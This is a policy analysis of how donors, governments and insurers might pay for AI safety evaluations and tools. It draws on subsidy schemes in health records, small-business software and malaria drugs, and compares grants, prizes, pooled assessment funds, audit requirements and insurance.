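Developers won't give donors free access to their laboratories, and much of the evidence that a tool was used is secret, including the unreleased model, the test questions and the faults that the test found. Donors can still check contracts and payments. To check anything more, they need an auditor who can see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the conditions for payment were met.

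An auditor could confirm that a developer tested the same model it later released. On the day of the test, the evaluator would compute a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and give it to the auditor. At release, the auditor would compute the fingerprint again, compare the two, and tell the donor only whether they matched.

Developers often adjust a model between testing and release, and even a trivial adjustment changes the fingerprint, so the released model no longer matches the tested one. A match also doesn't cover the filters and instructions that the developer adds around the model, which can affect its behaviour as much as the files do. A developer that runs the tool on its own computers could alter the logs, so the auditor would have to watch or repeat some of the runs.

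An evaluator may also be unable to reach a conclusion because the developer withheld information. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. Donors should pay the evaluator the same for that finding as for a pass or a fail, or the evaluator will have a reason to guess.

If auditing cost $100,000 per developer each year, it would add about 6 per cent to a top-up of $1.54 million, which donors could easily accept. But it would cost twice as much as a top-up of $50,000, so for tools that small, donors would have to share one auditor among many tools or settle for counting licences.

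## What subsidies for purchase and use did in other fields

American hospitals adopted electronic health records quickly once the government paid for their "meaningful use", although economists disagree about how much of the increase the payments caused. A British scheme offered small firms half-price software but reached fewer than 1 per cent of the firms it aimed to reach. In Kenya, researchers found that subsidised malaria drugs reached many more people, including many who didn't have malaria.

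### Paying hospitals to use electronic records

In February 2009, Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper charts with software. The payments had passed $30 billion by 2018, according to *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*. A hospital received the money only if an authorised testing body had certified the software and the hospital could show that its staff were using it for set purposes. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* lists these purposes as recording particular patient data, using automated advice when treating patients, exchanging information with other providers and reporting on quality.

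*Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (Lite, Gordon and Stern, 2020) describes how the requirements grew in three stages. The first stage gave doctors 15 core objectives, mainly about recording and reporting information. The second required the software to do more, and the third put more weight on patients' health. From 2015, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid paid less to doctors who didn't take part.

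*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98 per cent of hospitals took part in the subsidy programme and that they received $21.8 billion of the money. The proportion of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4 per cent in 2008 to 83.8 per cent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*.

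Some of that would have happened anyway, since software was getting better and cheaper. To estimate how much, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the money with 851 that couldn't (Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*). Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual gain went from 0.1 to 3.3 points (University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017)).

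Adoption therefore sped up by 11 percentage points a year at the eligible hospitals and by 3.2 at the others, and the payments might explain the difference of 7.8 points a year. Over the five years from 2011 to 2015, that adds up to 39 points, or about 1,700 hospitals. Hospitals received about $21 billion, which works out to a cost of roughly $13 million for each additional adopter.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, so the comparison group consisted of different kinds of hospital, with different needs and budgets. Adoption was already growing at different rates in the two groups before the payments started. New technology also tends to spread slowly at first and then faster, so the eligible hospitals, which were further along, might have sped up more without any subsidy. The result also depends on how the change is measured.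 In relative terms, the ineligible hospitals sped up more, since their annual gain grew about 33-fold, though from almost nothing, while the eligible hospitals' gain grew about fourfold.

Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2015), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, made a much less favourable estimate. Among independent hospitals, adoption rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011, and they calculated that it would have reached 67 per cent without the Act. On those figures, only about one adopter in eight adopted because of the subsidy. Because the subsidy was available to every adopter, each additional adoption cost $48 million. They also estimated that adoption would have reached 77 per cent by 2013 anyway, so the Act brought that level of adoption forward by two years.

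The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Incidental Economist's *What did the HITECH Act do?* explains that Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter if it had either electronic notes by doctors or electronic ordering of treatments. That is why they put adoption in 2008 at 48 per cent, while the usual figure is 9.4 per cent. Their data also stop in 2011, the year payments began, and so leave out most of the period in which Adler-Milstein and Jha found the largest gains. The Act probably sped up adoption a good deal, but $13 million per additional hospital looks like the optimistic end of the range.

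Neither study separates the effect of the payments from that of the threatened penalties, because the same law created both. AJMC's *EHR adoption in US hospitals progresses but challenges persist* credits both "carrot and stick", and notes that small and rural hospitals lagged and so faced the penalties.

### What the hospitals got for the money

Doctors complained that the records were hard to use, and researchers have linked them to burnout. Lite and colleagues also report that data exchange between hospitals improved slowly even as adoption rose sharply. In 2018 the government renamed the programme "Promoting Interoperability" and focused it on data exchange.

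The payment rules may have contributed. According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations*, the programme measured success by required processes, such as how many secure messages a hospital sent, and some people called it a "check the box" exercise. Hospitals tended to adopt the required functions before more advanced ones. Testing bodies examined each product before hospitals installed it, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* says the evaluations meant to follow installation "were never effective". A certified product could therefore still work badly on the ward.

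The benefits to patients are less clear than the rise in adoption. There is fairly good evidence that electronic records make care safer, although much of it compares hospitals that had full systems with hospitals that had hardly any. Researchers haven't found that meeting the meaningful-use thresholds changed spending per patient. Julia Adler-Milstein said in Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) that the programme might not feel like money well spent yet, but would in a decade.

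### Half-price software for small British firms

Britain's Help to Grow: Digital began in January 2022 with £296 million and a target of 100,000 small and medium-sized firms over about three and a half years. It paid half the cost of approved software for up to a year, to a maximum of £5,000. The government closed it to applications after 13 months. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), the official evaluation, counted 1,507 applications, 1,377 vouchers issued and 830 redeemed. The redeemed vouchers were worth £992 on average and cost £823,505 in total, less than 0.3 per cent of the budget.

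The application process wasn't to blame. Most of the applicants who answered a survey were satisfied with it, and one official said a firm could apply and find out whether it was eligible in the time it took to make a cup of tea or coffee. The evaluators found other reasons:

- Many firms had never heard of the scheme. The commonest way to find out about it was from a company selling the software.
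- The list of products was short. It covered customer records, accounting and, from July 2022, online shops, with 16 sellers in all. Some of the best-known sellers were missing.
- Firms that had bought basic software during the pandemic often couldn't use the voucher to upgrade it.
- Firms with fewer than five employees couldn't apply for the first six months, yet they went on to redeem 46 per cent of the vouchers.
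- The government planned to offer one-to-one advice but closed the scheme before it started.

The short list was partly deliberate. After fraud in the pandemic support schemes, officials were wary of unreliable sellers and set strict requirements for them. They also planned to add products later. The evaluators reasonably thought a looser approach would also have drawn criticism, but the caution left many firms with little to buy.

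The voucher also didn't cover the staff time needed to switch software. Suppose a firm buys software for £2,000 a year and spends ten working days, at £200 a day, moving its records and training staff. The first-year cost is £4,000, and a £1,000 voucher covers a quarter of it. One firm told the evaluators that switching took about six weeks. Others said they would rather keep a clumsy system they knew than spend time they didn't have on a new one.

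It is hard to say how many of the 830 purchases would have happened without the voucher. In a follow-up survey, 75 per cent of respondents said they wouldn't have bought the software without it. But only 9 per cent of the firms contacted replied, and 6 of the 17 buyers who discussed the question in interviews said they would have bought it anyway. Many already knew which product they wanted, although the scheme was meant to reach firms that knew little about digital technology.

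A similar scheme in Singapore has been much more successful. It started in 2017, pays up to 70 per cent of the cost for most firms, offers far more products and gives access to consultants. By March 2022 more than 80,000 firms had used it, about 27 per cent of the country's small and medium-sized firms. The evaluators caution that the Singapore scheme had years to develop and may carry a higher risk of fraud. The comparison can't show whether the larger discount, the wider choice of products or the consultants mattered most.

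### Cheap malaria drugs in Kenya

The best evidence on how people respond to the size of a subsidy comes from a randomised experiment in *Price Subsidies, Diagnostic Tests, and Targeting of Malaria Treatment* (Cohen, Dupas and Schaner, 2015). It covered 2,789 households near four drug shops in western Kenya in 2009. At the time, artemisinin combination therapies were the only class of malaria drug that still worked well in Africa. International donors were planning to pay about 95 per cent of their wholesale price, in the hope that shops would sell them cheaply.

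The researchers gave each household vouchers for the drug at a price chosen at random. One group paid the full price, about $6.25 for an adult dose. The others got a subsidy of 92, 88 or 80 per cent and paid $0.50, $0.75 or $1.25. With the 92 per cent subsidy, the share of illnesses treated with the drug rose from 19 to 41 per cent. The smaller subsidies raised it almost as much, and the differences between the three subsidies were too small to distinguish from chance.

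Shop staff offered some buyers a free malaria test after they had paid, so the test couldn't affect the decision to buy. At the 92 per cent subsidy, only 56 per cent of the people taking the drug had malaria, compared with about 75 per cent at the two smaller subsidies. Children were the patients most likely to have malaria and to die of it, and at the higher prices households bought just as many doses for them but fewer for adults. At $0.50 the drug cost about the same as the cheapest older malaria drug, so adults who weren't sure what was wrong with them bought it. At $0.75 they were more likely to choose something cheaper.

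Cohen and colleagues combined these results with some assumptions about public clinics to estimate two kinds of mistake.

| Subsidy | Malaria cases not treated with the drug | Other illnesses treated with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 5% |
| 92% | 35% | 27% |
| 88% | 32% | 14% |
| 80% | 29% | 15% |
| 80%, with cheap tests | 21% | 13% |

Treating the wrong illness wastes money, can delay the right treatment and helps the malaria parasite become resistant, much as overuse does with antibiotics. On these estimates, the 80 per cent subsidy did better than the 92 per cent subsidy on both counts and cost less. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the group offered the 92 per cent subsidy may, by chance, have included unusually few people with malaria. If so, the 80 per cent subsidy raised the share of buyers with malaria by about 5 percentage points instead of 18.

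Some households also got vouchers for a malaria test at the shop, either free or for $0.19. The vouchers raised the share of illnesses that people tested for malaria from about 21 to 42 per cent, but had no clear effect on how many they treated with the drug. More than half of the patients who tested negative took it anyway. The researchers, like official guidelines at the time, had advised giving it to young children whatever the result, but 49 per cent of patients over five who tested negative also took it.

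They had some reason to distrust the result. The microscope tests that clinics used missed about 31 per cent of malaria cases in the field. The new test missed about 5 per cent, but most households had never heard of it. The study lasted only a few months, and people might trust the new test more after using it for longer.

### Lessons for a handful of large developers

Help to Grow: Digital had to reach 100,000 firms, most of which weren't looking for it. The largest AI developers are few enough that a donor could quickly ask each one which safety tools it would install. A short list of approved tools would then do little harm, if it included the ones they named. The rule on upgrades is harder to get right. Refusing to subsidise upgrades avoids paying for existing use, but it also excludes developers that already run a basic version and might adopt a better one.

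Money would have less effect on developers than it had on hospitals. HITECH paid the average eligible hospital about $5 million, which is a small sum for the largest developers. A payment of that size could still cover the engineers who install a tool, and so help a safety team justify the expense of a tool it wants, but it wouldn't persuade a developer to accept a long delay.

Penalties could matter more to a developer than payments of that size, but a charity can't impose them. The American government could threaten hospitals with them because it pays for so many of their patients. It also buys AI services, and could pay less to developers that don't test their models. The effect would depend on how much of a developer's income came from government contracts.

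The Kenyan result on prices carries over only in part. Charging a little more put off people who probably didn't have malaria. Buyers often had a fair idea of whether the illness was malaria, and they wanted the same thing as the donor, because the drug doesn't help people without the disease. A developer that has to pay something for a safety test will also be selective, but it will test the models whose failure would hurt the company most, which may not be the models most dangerous to everyone else. Donors should therefore specify which models they will pay to test, for example every new model above a set level of capability, and use the developer's payment only to check that the tool is useful.

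A subsidy in Kenya doubled malaria testing without clearly changing treatment. A subsidy for AI safety evaluations could likewise produce many more reports without changing what developers release. Kenyan households could at least learn from experience that the test was reliable, but developers seldom get such feedback on rare dangers.

### Lessons for the many firms that deploy AI

Thousands of companies, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's example, build products on other companies' models. They are much more like the customers of Help to Grow: Digital than like Anthropic. Many have no safety staff, and a discount on a monitoring tool is of little use to a firm that doesn't know it needs one or has nobody to read the alerts.

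For these firms, a donor would have to pay for help as well as software. According to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*, HITECH spent $657 million on 62 regional centres to support adoption. That is about $10.6 million per centre. Nobody can say how much the centres raised adoption, because hospitals were getting large payments at the same time. But in the British evaluators' survey of firms that had applied, 48 per cent said they had needed extra support to install their software, and most of those that got it relied on the seller.

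Sellers are also the cheapest way to tell firms about a subsidy. Companies that provide AI models already bill their customers every month and could mention the subsidy on the bill. But the money may then go to the sellers that advertise best, as it did with Maryland's cybersecurity credit.

A subsidy open to every deployer would probably go first to careful firms that were already looking for a tool. Donors could target it better by choosing firms according to what their AI does. In Kenya, a patient's age was an easy way to judge need. Among people who were ill, 54 per cent of children under five had malaria, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 14 or over. The equivalent for a deployer might be whether its system recommends drug doses or writes advertisements. A donor can find that out without inspecting the software, although a firm could misdescribe its product to qualify for the subsidy.

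The meaningful-use rules are a reason to check the tool again after installation. A security filter may pass every laboratory test and then do nothing because the customer has switched it off or set it to ignore most warnings. An auditor could visit only a sample of the thousands of deployers. Sending each system a few harmless test attacks would be cheaper than visiting and would show whether the filter was still working.

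### Why these cases say little about invention

Electronic records, accounting software and the malaria drug were all on sale before the subsidies began, just as the pneumococcal vaccines were nearly ready before donors launched their commitment. The results are therefore evidence about adoption, not about whether a promise to pay for use would persuade a toolmaker to spend years developing a new tool.

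Lite and colleagues looked for a sign of this in venture capital. American health software companies raised $2.7 billion from 2000 until the HITECH Act passed, and $6.2 billion from then until August 2018. The share of deals involving companies at the earliest stage grew by 13.6 percentage points more than in the rest of health care, but no faster than in other kinds of software. Investors may have become keener on young software companies of all kinds, and the researchers don't claim that the Act caused the change.

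A subsidy can also disappoint the companies it is meant to encourage, as the British scheme did. Two sellers had to work out how to build the voucher into their online sales, and some hired staff to handle the orders they expected. Only one of the sellers interviewed saw a notable rise in sales to small firms. A toolmaker that had been through this would want guaranteed orders before hiring for the next scheme.

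## Grants, prizes, pooled fees and required audits as alternatives

A subsidy tied to use requires a tool that donors can specify and a sale that triggers the payment. If either is missing, a grant works better. If developers don't want outside tests at all, legally requiring the tests can do more than any subsidy a charity could afford, though developers may buy the cheapest test the law accepts.

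### Grants for tools with no specification or no price

Nobody can yet write a contract clause that describes a reliable deception detector. Some toolmakers give their software away, so there is no price for a subsidy to top up. Paying for each download of a free tool would invite the kind of spam that the tea protocol attracted. A grant avoids these problems because it pays for the team's time.

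In the earlier worked example, the toolmaker would spend $20 million for an even chance of getting $3 million back, so a grant of $18.5 million would let it break even. The top-up also costs donors $18.5 million on average. But if the test fails, they pay nothing and the toolmaker loses its $20 million. With a grant, the donors bear most of that risk.

Donors who give grants also have to estimate the team's chance of success correctly. If they assume 50 per cent and the real chance is 25 per cent, each working test costs them an average of $74 million in grants instead of $37 million. A team that knew its chance was 25 per cent would turn down a top-up calculated for 50 per cent, but it would accept the grant.

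A grant can also help adoption. Once donors have paid for development, the toolmaker needs to recover only the cost of upkeep. The eight developers in the example would together cover that cost without a further subsidy, unless the test was too expensive to install.

The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests two other ways for governments to get interpretability tools used. Federal laboratories could sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to attack and repair systems meant for high-stakes work. Agencies could also count a poor understanding of a model as a cost when they compare bids. If this added $1 million to a $10 million bid, a rival with a better-understood model could win at $10.5 million. This would require ranking developers' interpretability work, which the memo acknowledges is currently hard to do.

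### Prizes for reaching a milestone

Rehse and Valet (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose a series of prizes for AI models that reach set levels of safety. Their policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, describes these steps:

1. The EU defines a milestone in terms of both safety and general performance.
2. It announces a reward in advance.
3. The first developer whose model reaches the milestone collects the reward.
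4. Other developers can still compete for the next milestone.

A milestone might require a model to answer factual questions correctly at a certain rate. It also needs a performance requirement, because a model that never answered anything would be safe but useless. Testers would measure safety by trying to make the model misbehave, and other people would check whether they had succeeded. Members of the public would judge general performance by comparing models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

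The brief draws on the history of scaling laws, the regular improvements in performance that developers get from larger models and more data. Investors put in billions because they could predict the results. Safety prizes are meant to lead developers to methods that improve safety just as predictably when they spend more.

To set the reward, the EU would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest prize that would make them compete. Because developers have a reason to exaggerate, the brief proposes a technique called choice-matching. The survey would also ask what each developer would pay for an advanced AI chip. The organisers would then offer each developer the chip at the price named by another that asked for a similar prize, ideally with an obligation to buy.

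Suppose a company needs a $20 million prize and would pay $25,000 for a chip. If it claims to need $60 million, the organisers match it with a company that does need that much and values a chip at $40,000. The first company then has to pay $40,000 for a chip and loses $15,000. This discourages inflated claims only if companies with expensive research plans also value chips more highly.

The penalty looks too small. If exaggerating raised the company's expected winnings by $1 million, it would have to overpay for 67 chips before honesty became the better choice. The rule also seems to reward understatement, since a company that claimed to need only $10 million might buy chips for less than it would willingly pay, though the risk of too small a prize limits that temptation. Rehse and Valet acknowledge that companies might misunderstand the survey or collude to push up the rewards. Collusion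 would be fairly easy with only a handful of serious competitors. The brief advises setting rewards on the high side when in doubt.

A prize could also go to a toolmaker, with the advantage that, unlike a payment on use, it doesn't depend on how many developers sign up. In the worked example, donors had to set aside $59 million for the top-up needed by a toolmaker that thought three and eight users equally likely. A prize of about $41 million could replace that top-up. The average cost to donors would be the same, but they would need less money in reserve and the toolmaker would face less risk.

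A prize has to be larger when toolmakers compete for it. If two toolmakers each have a 50 per cent chance of success and only the first to succeed is paid, each has a 37.5 per cent chance of winning. With eight users, the prize has to rise from $37 million to about $50 million, but the chance that at least one toolmaker succeeds rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

Prizes do less for adoption. The incentive from a prize for a tool ends when the tool works, and developers may then ignore the tool. Under the ZEW plan, by contrast, the winning developer has already adopted whatever made its model safe, and the EU could require it to publish the model so that others can copy the method.

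The EU might also pay for progress that would have come anyway. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of common misconceptions rise with general capability, which suggests that a developer could reach a milestone for factual accuracy just by building a bigger model. Users already want accurate answers, so accuracy is a poor target for public money. Resistance to attempts to extract weapons advice would be a better target.

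Some prizes carry no money. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for AI safety, modelled on the Baldrige award for well-run American companies. An analysis commissioned by the US standards agency put that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. These figures probably overstate the effect, because well-run companies and safe workplaces are more likely to apply for such honours. A medal is cheap enough to be worth trying, but it wouldn't give a small toolmaker money to pay its staff.

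### Pooled fees

A subsidy paid through developers lets them choose a lenient evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes instead that leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators.

Each developer might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so contributions would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set entry requirements for evaluators and rotate them between developers after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

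If six developers each paid $10 million a year into a fund, it would raise $60 million a year. At $50 million each, it would raise $300 million. The test in the worked example needs about $16 million a year to break even, or about $2.7 million from each of six users. The smaller fund could pay for three such tests and the larger one for 18.

The plan depends on developers agreeing to pay. A developer that stayed out would save at least $10 million a year and still benefit from any public trust that the fund created. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund with its members' money, but a contributor could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report. Compulsory fees have a small legal precedent in Illinois, which can charge large developers for the cost of running its AI safety law.

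Pooling also creates a single large buyer, which makes hold-up worse because a toolmaker has nowhere else to sell. To get new tools built, the fund would have to commit to prices several years ahead, much as the vaccine donors did.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory hired its own auditor.

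The economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the usual audit system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction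 at the dirtiest plants.

The economists changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. A fund that paid evaluators centrally but never checked their work would copy only part of the system. To check it, the fund could have a second team repeat some of the tests on the same version of a model.

Random assignment is also harder with so few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. If only two teams can test models for biological weapons risks, the fund can choose between them at random, but each developer will soon know both. Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas a developer that got a bad report from a private fund might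 carry on as before.

### Promised and required audits

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord released in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

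A duty or public promise to test creates demand by making it expensive not to. Suppose a test is worth $0.5 million a year to a developer, and going without one would cost it $3 million in fines and lost trust. The developer would then pay up to $3.5 million for the test. The toolmaker in the worked example needs only $2.7 million from each of six customers, so it could build the test without a donor.

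This works only if the duty requires that particular test or one equally good. If a $200,000 audit also satisfies the rule, the developer avoids the same $3 million loss and saves $2.5 million. Auditors will then compete on price and speed, and a toolmaker that spent $20 million on a better test will lose the business.

The accord sets no such standard. Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

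Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. Arbel recounts that OpenAI publicly committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to its safety team and later gave the team 1 to 2 per cent. A toolmaker would be unwise to hire staff based on the accord alone.

No American state yet has an audit requirement in force. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, according to KPMG. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that neither law requires independent audits of developers' compliance. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

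From January 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of developers of the largest AI models with revenue above $500 million a year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must be independent and have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The report must explain each way the developer fell short, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

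The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity from a critical report may worry a developer more. But the audit checks whether a developer has obeyed the law and its own published safety plan, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. An auditor could do much of this work by reading documents and interviewing staff, without buying any new evaluations.

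The EU's rules come closer to creating demand for evaluations. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they meet the law by following a code of practice or in some other way.

Under the code, a developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model for severe risks such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. It must give them enough computing power and time, and the code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. It must also give them enough access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with its safeguards removed, and a subsidy alone can't secure that kind of access.

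The code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The think tank interface had recommended requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption after a failed four-week search. It argued that a default requirement would give new evaluators the certainty they needed to enter the market.

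That certainty depends on the audit requirement staying in force. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and New York dropped an audit clause before it took effect. A toolmaker that needs three years of sales will discount a requirement that might last only one year, just as antibiotic companies discount a payment scheme whose terms may change.

### When an insurer would pay for safety research

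Insurers want fewer accidents because they pay for them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when this incentive makes insured companies safer than they would be without cover. Insurance can make a company more careless, since someone else bears the loss. But insurers can also charge careful customers less, refuse cover to those that skip safety checks, and fund research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the added carelessness.

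Trout argues that insurers would do the most good for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers already punish companies for faulty products, but a developer has too little reason to prevent damage larger than it could pay for.

Safety research costs a lot up front, and rival companies can benefit from the results. Suppose a $10 million project would cut the expected claims against each of six developers by $3 million. If six insurers cover one developer each, none will pay $10 million to save $3 million. A single insurer covering all six would save $18 million, so it would fund the project. Trout recommends a specialised insurer of this kind, preferably a mutual, which its customers own.

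Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. He proposes a law that would make the largest developers buy cover for catastrophic risks and bar them from relying on pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

An insurer has little reason to prevent losses it doesn't have to cover. In the earlier example, a $1 million test removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion of harm to the public. On average, the test would save the public $10 million, but an insurer whose policy paid out at most $1 billion would save only $1 million, the price of the test. If courts didn't hold the developer responsible, the insurer would save nothing. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurers could reward outside evaluation with lower premiums, but only if liability law made developers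 answerable for the harm.

Insurers may also set prices badly. Critics of regulation by insurance, whom Trout cites, have found insurers that undercharged to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. An insurer would have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so it would need good evaluations to set its prices. It might therefore be eager to buy safety tools, and a mandatory insurer could require every customer to use them. A toolmaker can't count on that income until such an insurer exists.

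### Combining the methods

Donors can share the risk of development with the toolmaker. If they give the toolmaker in the worked example a $10 million grant at the start, the top-up it needs falls from $1.54 million to about $0.71 million per developer-year. Donors still pay $18.5 million on average, but the toolmaker loses $10 million instead of $20 million if the test fails, and a small company is more likely to survive the smaller loss. The top-up still gives the toolmaker a reason to produce something developers will use.

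Lawmakers could later use the top-up's qualifying specification. Arbel argues that rewards offered now can produce the benchmarks and routine practices that a future law will need. Courts could also treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence suits against developers. A law requiring a test that meets a proven specification would be much harder to satisfy with a cheap audit.

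Once such a law took effect, donors would be paying for tests that developers had to run anyway. Donors could then end the top-up if developers' own payments had risen enough to replace it (in this example, about $1.21 million a year from each of eight developers). The contract would have to include this condition from the start, or the toolmaker would fear losing the subsidy before the higher payments arrived. For a useful test that no law required, donors could keep the top-up, or refund a developer's installation costs if those were the obstacle.

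Grants can also make an existing duty harder to avoid. A developer in the EU can skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Each new team that donors train and equip makes this exception harder to use, and developers would then have to pay for the team's evaluations themselves.
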